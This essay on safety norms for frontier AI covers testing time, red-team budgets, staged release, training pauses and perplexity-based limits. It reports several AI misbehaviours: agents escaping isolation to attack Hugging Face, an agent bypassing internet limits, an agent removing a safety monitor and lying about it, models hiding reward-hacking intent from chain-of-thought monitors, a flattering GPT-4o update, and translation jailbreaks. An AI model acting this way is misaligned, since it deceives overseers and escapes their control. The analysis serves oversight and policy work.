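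A written safety case can combine evidence that doesn't fit a single number. A developer could argue that its model can't carry out a certain attack, or that it can but the safeguards would stop it, and outsiders could examine each step. Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 is one example. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and published its findings in March, after Anthropic had released the model. A review at that stage can improve the argument but is too late to inform the release decision.

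Many safety cases compare a new model with an earlier one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned partly that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk. This kind of comparison saves work when the two models are alike, but it also carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment.

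Combining these forms would close some of the loopholes. A norm could require qualified people to test the final version for 20 business days, with access to a copy without safeguards, and allow a shorter test if the developer published its reasons before release. The three-day developer might have a good reason, such as that its model was a cheaper copy of one that specialists had tested for a month, and an outsider could check that claim by comparing the two. If its only reason was that a rival was about to release, it would have to say so publicly. Such a norm couldn't guarantee that a model was safe, but a company could follow it, and an evaluator with access to the records could tell whether it had.

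### Dividing the red-team budget

A developer with enough money for 1,000 hours of red-teaming still has to decide what to look for. The EU Code requires signatories to consider four main risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hours spent on one aren't available for another, or for harms outside the list. UK AISI reports that INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation, advises starting with which decision a test result would affect. If a developer would release the model whatever a test found, it should use those hours for something else.

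Dividing tests between languages raises the question of fairness most clearly. Suppose 90% of conversations with a model are in English and 1% are in Swahili, and the developer divides 30,000 tests in the same proportions, so English gets 27,000 and Swahili gets 300. If the tests find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 9,000 for English and 1 in 100 for Swahili.

In 100 million real conversations, those bounds allow for 10,000 failures in each language. Dividing tests by usage therefore sets the same limit on total failures in each language, but a Swahili speaker could face 90 times the risk an English speaker does without the tests revealing it. To give both the same assurance, the developer would also need 27,000 tests in Swahili and in every other language it offers.

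A developer could defend the unequal division by pointing out that the next hour of English testing protects more people. This argument is reasonable when the developer has tested neither language much, but it weakens as English testing continues. Going from 27,000 to 54,000 clean tests lowers the English bound only from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 18,000, while the same 27,000 extra tests would lower the Swahili bound from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,000. A developer that markets its model in Kenya also has a duty to its customers there, however few they are.

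English speakers also have a reason to care about testing in other languages, because attackers can use those languages to get around safeguards. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests with a public translation service. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but for 79% of them it complied with at least one of several translations into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so these figures don't describe current ones, but attackers will still choose whichever language the developer tested least.

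A recent test of biology safeguards shows a different conflict, between protecting people whom a model might endanger and helping people who need it. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes giving the model a mix of high-risk and safe biology questions after its limited release. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk questions and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk questions. A developer could reach that figure by making its model refuse every biology question, but the model would then be useless to students and doctors who need help with biology. A fair test therefore has to count both failures to refuse high-risk questions and failures to answer safe ones.

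Someone also has to decide what counts as a harm. Testers in California may not recognise a slur in Swahili, or know which false rumour could start violence before a Kenyan election. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines joint testing by several countries, using Kenya as a case study, and recommends that each participant lead work on at least one kind of harm, including how to measure and score it. It also recommends giving participants their own access to the model and computing power. Otherwise, a country could take part in a test without being able to investigate the problem it is most worried about.

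### OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but people evaluating the new o3 model had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors. One tester said that more capable models needed more caution and called the change "reckless", a quotation repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

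Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. This is plausible, since GPT-4's testers had to invent many methods that o3's testers could reuse. Comparing six months with a few days therefore exaggerates how much testing OpenAI gave up.

Automation is a weaker answer to two of the other complaints. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had used specialised fine-tuning to look for dangerous biological abilities only in older, less capable models. That work needs custom data and outside experts, so it is hard to speed up. Testers had also worked on *checkpoints*, versions of a model that the developer is still changing. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models. They may have been, but a small change late in training can matter,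 and OpenAI could have shown that it didn't by repeating the most important tests on the final models.

OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning and said that it followed best practice. Critics had no agreed number of days of testing to cite until the EU Code set one three months later.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users excessively. The update also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had passed its standard evaluations and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users,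 and later said this was "the wrong call".

None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, so running more of the same tests wouldn't have helped. A test for dangerous biology, for example, wouldn't have revealed the flattery even with a million conversations. The trial with users was misleading for a different reason, which is that people often enjoy flattery, so the fault could have improved the results.

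The expert testers had noticed the problem but had no score to prove it. A developer can't cancel every release because somebody feels uneasy, but it could delay one when experienced testers raise a warning, until someone has investigated. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such concerns block a launch even without clear numbers. The lawsuits over GPT-4o's week of testing are about its original launch in 2024, which was a separate decision from this update.

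### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a model in stages. Suppose 1% of users get it first and have a million conversations with it. If the model fails once in 10,000 conversations, about 100 failures will occur, instead of the 10,000 expected if all users had it. But if people report only one failure in fifty, the developer will hear about two of them, and it may hear about none if users like the behaviour, as with the GPT-4o update. The first users also take on risk for everyone who comes later, so the developer should tell them so and let them decline.

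In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations could then repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

Restricting access gave the early benefits to people who could protect others, which is a better use of a delay than keeping the model unused. It also left Anthropic to decide who received a defensive tool first. A small hospital with old computers may need help more than a large technology company, though the hospital might gain more from the company's repairs than from using the model. Published criteria for choosing the first users would make that decision easier to defend. Restricted access also does little about faults in the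 model's behaviour, since even a trustworthy customer can connect a faulty agent to important systems.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

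The model was also better in some ways. Jain said in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Persistence is useful in an agent that respects its limits but dangerous otherwise, so OpenAI couldn't simply subtract the faults from the improvements.

The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned product because of its own test results, but not what results it requires for release. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports Jain's statement that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify them. Without knowing which evaluations they were and what scores OpenAI required, outsiders can't tell whether the company would apply the same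 standard to its next model. Barez welcomed the decision but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. A harder test of its standards would be a profitable model that worked well for customers and endangered only other people.

### What waiting costs

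Delay harms patients, which counts against further testing, but this harm is easy to overestimate. Even if a model would help doctors find 40 more cancers early each week, four weeks of testing may prevent fewer than 160 early diagnoses.

A new model should be compared with the best tool doctors already have. If an existing model would find 35 of those 40 cancers, four weeks of waiting would mean 20 missed early diagnoses, not 160. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and the company had added two more models to the GPT-6 family the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers missed out on one model's improvements, which may matter a lot to some of them, but they still had access to advanced AI.

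A writer in Observer argued in October 2026 that companies should keep developing AI quickly but release it more slowly, much as laboratories create new drugs freely but can't sell them without safety tests. The comparison supports testing before release, but drug trials usually examine one compound for a particular use, while a general-purpose model has many uses and may change every few months. Slower release also wouldn't remove the danger, because an unreleased model can do damage while its developer is testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

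Drug regulators sometimes let seriously ill patients take an experimental drug before it is approved if they have no good alternative. A developer could similarly give hospitals early access to a medical model, with doctors checking its advice, while it continued testing the version for the public. This would shorten the wait for most of the patients whom a delay would harm most.

The returns from testing also fall over time. The first 30,000 clean conversations bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, and the next 30,000 only halve it. If each week of delay does patients about the same amount of harm, more testing eventually does more harm than good. That point might come within days for a model that can only summarise medical records, but much later for one that could help someone design a virus, because even a small reduction in the probability of a pandemic could save many lives.

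A developer can often shorten the delay by spending more. Ten teams working at once can examine ten dangers in the time one team needs to examine one, so the developer can pay for extra staff and computing power instead of making patients wait or exposing the public to an untested model. A company that cites waiting patients as its reason for a three-day test should therefore be able to show that it first tried to speed up the work. But some stages can't run in parallel, because testers need the first results before they know what to investigate next, and if they find a fault, the developer has to repair it and test the model again.

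## Which training-run choices have norms

A rule requiring a developer to test its model for thirty days before release protects people only from what the model does after release. The model is already running on the developer's computers during those thirty days, and often for months before. Trainers may be rewarding it for finishing long tasks, testers may be asking it to break into practice networks, and employees may be using it to write the company's software.

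### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

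The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to the shared channel for months and noticed the channel only after the attack. A rule about release wouldn't have applied during those months.

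The norms that would have applied are about isolation and monitoring. A developer should isolate a model from the outside world more strictly as the model becomes more capable, and even more strictly if testers have removed its safeguards. The developer should also assume that the isolation may fail, so someone who can stop the test must be watching. That person needs to see what the agents do as a group, because 1,200 separate records might each look harmless.

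Strict isolation keeps an agent off the internet, so it can't practise much of the work customers want from it. OpenAI still accepted both norms after the attack, and its August plans included securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring. The lawsuits over the attack may show whether general law already required such measures. Hugging Face discovered this failure when it was attacked. A developer could find such failures earlier by paying outsiders to look for gaps in a test environment before putting a dangerous model in it.

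### When to start or pause a run

Under the norm on starting a run, a developer should have its safeguards ready before the run produces a model that needs them. Security is needed before release because a thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist. If the developer learns during a run that its monitoring has failed, it should, under the same norm, pause the run until it has fixed the problem.

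OpenAI paused training in August and again in September. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

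The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

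Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and the company said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

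Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore accept the norm in principle. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared standards. But OpenAI will resume when it is "confident" and Anthropic when it is satisfied, and neither has published a test that outsiders could use to tell when that point has come.

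Amodei proposes a law that would require frontier companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block a run that posed an unacceptable risk, though someone would still have to define "unacceptable". The law would fill the gap that the EU AI Act and the two state laws leave at the start of training.

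Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, as the blog Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker*. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway. Dated plans and records of computing use could settle that. Another reader expected an employee to expose a fake pause, which is plausible but depends on someone being willing to risk their job.

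### Was Anthropic's delay publicity?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei published the essay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of publication, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Tech Trenches points out that the company had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its stock market filing of 26 October. The company later presented the same delay to the public as evidence of responsibility. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had raised a similar question about timing, because Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown came days after it reportedly filed confidentially for the listing.

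The October filing is also the best evidence that the delay was real. Misleading investors in such a document is a legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. The share price is weak evidence of a motive, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy shares regardless of what Amodei had written.

A real delay can still be good publicity, so the more important question is whether six weeks was enough. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up about half of it. But that measures how much of its lead Anthropic would give up, not how much safer the next model will be. We can't judge that from the 18,000 repairs either without knowing how serious the faults were. Six weeks is best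 understood as a minimum that Anthropic chose by judgement, and its promise to extend the delay if necessary matters more than its initial length.

### What to reward

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for its rewards. Developers can look for this by reading the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, because a model that intends to cheat on a coding test will often write that down. The norm is not to reward or punish the chain of thought itself, because a model that loses points for writing about cheating may stop writing about it but keep cheating.

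In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by tampering with the checks. A second model that read the chain of thought caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% when it could see only the first model's actions. When the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and still cheated often. The researchers recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even though this means leaving some unpleasant reasoning in place.

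Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made the wider argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They called the ability to read a model's reasoning a fragile opportunity, which developers could lose by training directly on the chain of thought or by adopting new kinds of model that reason without words. The paper recommends that developers measure how well they can still monitor their models, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding how to train, but it doesn't propose an absolute ban on either practice.

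The argument is stronger now that developers rely on this kind of monitoring. OpenAI made it one of the safeguards in its August plans. In October, the company said that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If an agent's final report is false, the truth may appear only in its reasoning.

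A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is useful even if it misses some cheating, and training against it would make it miss more. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines a model's answer, so a chain of thought with no sign of cheating proves little, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

This norm is more precise than the one on starting a run, since a developer can ask whether any reward depended on the text of the chain of thought. Some cases are still unclear. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had rewarded its R1 model for reasoning in one language instead of mixing several. That made the reasoning easier to read, and a reward for consistent language gives a model much less reason to hide cheating than a penalty for admitting it does. A norm could permit rewards for readability but forbid rewards that depend on what the model admits.

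A developer can also break the norm by accident. The software that assigns rewards is supposed to read only the model's answer or actions, but a programming error can pass it the reasoning as well. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that such an error had given its reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Outsiders learned of this only because the company told them. An evaluator who could read the reward code and a sample of its inputs could have found the error independently, perhaps early enough for Anthropic to repeat the affected training.

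### Whether a new model may help to build its successor

Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. In *full recursive self-improvement*, an AI system would build its successor without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, warned that this might increase the risk of humans losing control, because any weakness in how people secure, monitor and shape one model would matter more if that model built the next. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR later estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase.

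Davidson (2025) proposed an early version of the norm in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. Developers would watch for evidence that AI was about to accelerate AI progress significantly, and pause if it appeared before they had protective measures in place. Under Amodei's version, Anthropic instead waits a fixed 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, which a qualified agency could extend.

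A fixed wait has little effect on slow progress but greatly slows fast progress. Suppose the next model takes 120 days to build, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after, to 60 days, then 30, then 15. Without a wait, ten generations would take about 240 days, and so would a hundred. The table shows the effect of requiring the developer to wait before each of the ten, assuming that capabilities work stops during the wait.

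| Wait before each generation | Most generations possible in a year | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 240 days |
| 14 days | 26 | 380 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 840 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 1,140 days |

This supports Amodei's claim that a waiting period could stop the process from "accelerating out of control". It also shows that 14 days would be a loose limit, because it would allow 26 generations of AI in a year, and people would have trouble understanding and testing that many. The real limit is even looser, since Anthropic may continue capability research with its older models during the waiting period.

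Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, called Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait almost too inadequate for words. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a scenario in which self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a far more dangerous level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add 84 days in total. Anthropic argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor, and says it may lengthen the wait over time.

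Amodei hasn't published evidence that 14 days, or 60 to 90, is the right length. One way to judge these figures is by the work people need to do during the wait. The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, so a 14-day wait would end halfway through them. A 60-day wait would leave about a month after that to investigate the results. Anthropic could reply that it starts testing before training ends. In that case, the wait should last until tests on the finished model are complete, and a fixed number of days would only be a minimum.

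So far only Anthropic has adopted such a wait. It should be able to tell from its access logs whether researchers used the new model too early, but not always what they used it for. If the model writes a program that makes experiments run faster, both safety and capability researchers will benefit, and Anthropic decides for itself whether writing that program counts as safety work. The wording also doesn't specify what happens before day one. A model near the end of its training may be almost as capable as the finished version, so a strict rule would have to cover unfinished versions too.

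### When to stop at a capability level

Under some norms, developers would stop when a model becomes too capable for the available safeguards, regardless of the date. Before the current debate, *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that whenever a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would be notified and pause theirs too. They would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

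By similar reasoning, Amodei proposes a law that would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. According to Diario TI, he would have a qualified agency set the thresholds and proposes none himself.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that developers should agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

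*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. Pretraining teaches a model to assign a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Researchers also call this number the *loss*. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. For example, if a model gives the next three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, its uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

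OpenAI measured its models on company code that it had kept out of their training. The table gives the log-perplexities Pachocki published, as The Free Press Journal reported them in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The other two numerical columns are calculated on the assumption that these are natural logarithms, and the average probability is a geometric mean.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
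|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Pachocki expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

A limit on pretraining loss is easier to follow and check than one based on dangerous abilities. Developers record the loss throughout pretraining and can often predict its final value, so they could stop before crossing the limit. An evaluator with access to the records could detect a breach during the run.

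The evidence for any particular limit is much weaker. The first three rows describe what OpenAI noticed after training each model, and Pachocki conceded that nobody could have predicted those abilities at those levels. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 extrapolates to models that don't exist yet. If a dangerous ability appears at 0.72, a limit of 0.70 will be too late. The proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

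Perplexity also has technical weaknesses, and Mint's *Explained* lists several that Pachocki acknowledged. The most serious is that it doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved between the two models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

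Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. Suppose two equally good models read the same line of code and the negative logarithms add up to 8 for each. If one model splits the line into ten tokens and the other into eight, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this problem, but developers would still need a common set of test data that none of them had trained on. They would also have an incentive to do badly on it, because a company that left most code out of its pretraining data could comply with a limit based on code while building a model dangerous in biology.

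Better prediction doesn't always mean more correct answers, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can have better perplexity than a more accurate one. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 55% every time gets all ten right, with a perplexity of 1.82. A model that gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth gets one wrong, but its perplexity is lower, and therefore better, at 1.11.

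Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. If it were 0.60 for OpenAI's code, a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same drop would remove about a sixth. Equal drops in loss may therefore represent very different gains in ability.

Sam Altman endorsed common limits. No other developer had agreed to the proposal when Pachocki published it, but Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but said basing a limit on it had three drawbacks. The two companies have begun to share the data that a common limit would need, but have not yet agreed on the limit.

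Pachocki also wanted developers to agree on standards for red-teaming safety cases, which means looking for flaws in the written argument for a model's safety, before they first use new models. Red-teaming at that point would protect the company's own systems and others on the internet, whereas a safety case completed for release would come after months of internal work. It would also make up for some of perplexity's weaknesses. A perplexity limit could determine when a developer has to stop and present its safety case, and reviewers could then ask about reinforcement learning, biology and anything else perplexity had missed.

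### How good a first guess has to be

Six weeks, 14 days and a loss of 0.70 are all partly guesses, but that isn't necessarily a reason to reject them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that rigorous standards could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them as they learn. He thought critics should focus less on how well a company had justified its first version and more on how often it revised its commitments and whether it resolved the open questions. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, whose policies follow this approach.

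His argument works best when a wrong guess is easy to correct. If a 14-day wait is too short for testers to finish, Anthropic can use 30 days for the next model. A capability limit is different if the first model to cross it can do something irreversible. The initial limit should then be cautious, and developers should have to justify loosening it.

A company also needs to record what each guess achieved, or it can't show that its revised numbers are better. After January, Anthropic could publish the security and alignment standard it had wanted to meet, how far short it had fallen in November, and whether six weeks closed the gap. After each 14-day wait, it could report what testers found and whether they later found anything that a longer wait would have caught.

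Some critics think no adjustment of this size would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes careful companies can make the risks very small. They disagree about how hard the safety problem is, and the length of a waiting period can't settle that.

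The companies' numbers also reflect their own view of how much delay is acceptable. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that most of the experts surveyed agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. By that standard, Anthropic's 14 days and any figure that OpenAI suggests are only initial proposals. Most respondents also thought different decisions needed different thresholds, so the threshold for closer testing might be lower than the one for stopping a run.

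## Whether developers keep these norms, and who can check

A threshold for stopping a training run does nothing if the developer crosses it and keeps training. Some people therefore doubt that safety norms matter unless a law backs them, because a company under pressure can ignore them and outsiders may never find out. Others point out that companies have delayed models and given outside evaluators access when no law required it. To settle this, we would need to know whether developers keep their commitments, and whether they would have done less without them.

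### What 16 companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that eventually signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses external red-teamers. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

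The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%). Apple was also the last to sign, in July 2024, so it had the least time to publish anything.

Companies did worse on red-teaming, averaging 35%. Seven showed that they red-teamed their models internally, and eight showed that they used outsiders. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the commitments. Six companies scored zero on all three indicators.

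The average for securing model weights was lower still, at 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in a chart. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, is scored 0% in the lower average and 100% in the higher one. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, which fits the lower figure. The discrepancy changes the overall average by only about 0.6 percentage points.

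The commitment to watermark AI-generated sound and images distorts the overall average more. Companies averaged 92% on it, partly because those that make no models for generating sound or images got the points automatically. Without that commitment's four indicators, the overall average would be about 47%.

All these scores measure what companies disclosed. A firm that tested its models for two months and published nothing would get no points for red-teaming, while a firm that described a two-day exercise in a blog post could get full marks. The three-day and thirty-day developers would score the same if they published equally good accounts. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing the evidence, since only one of the eight commitments required public reports. Companies also have good reason to say little about how they protect model weights,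 because a detailed description could help a thief.

Some companies claimed more safety testing than they publicly documented. Six of the seven original signatories, all but Inflection, said in 2024 that they tested models both internally and externally. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of external red-teaming for only four of those six (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Amazon and Microsoft may have done it too, but the only public evidence was their own statements.

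The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company published an account of what its models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway because it is also good advertising. Measuring the effect of the commitments requires comparing these companies with themselves before they signed, or with similar companies that never signed.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies, and ran up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

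| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

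The grades for risk assessment are the most relevant to testing, because reviewers judged the tests companies had run, not their promises. But in this index, too, a company's silence can be hard to interpret. The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five overall. Answering is one of the indicators, so it may have earned them credit directly, and it also gave reviewers more to praise. The institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice.

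NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, the French developer in last place, told AFP that the index didn't suit its way of developing models. Mistral lets users download and modify its models. Its objection is reasonable for measures such as monitoring, which a developer can't do on someone else's computer. It is weaker for testing before release, which matters more when nobody can recall the model. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey and got no reply.

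Companies could also object that one of the 37 indicators is whether they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful developer might reject such a ban, so this indicator measures a company's opinions more than its conduct. But one indicator can't explain the gap between a C+ and an F.

The strongest evidence against voluntary norms is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model neared a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Within months, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused or delayed some training. Written pledges are therefore a poor guide to what developers will do, and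 developers sometimes do more than they promised.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

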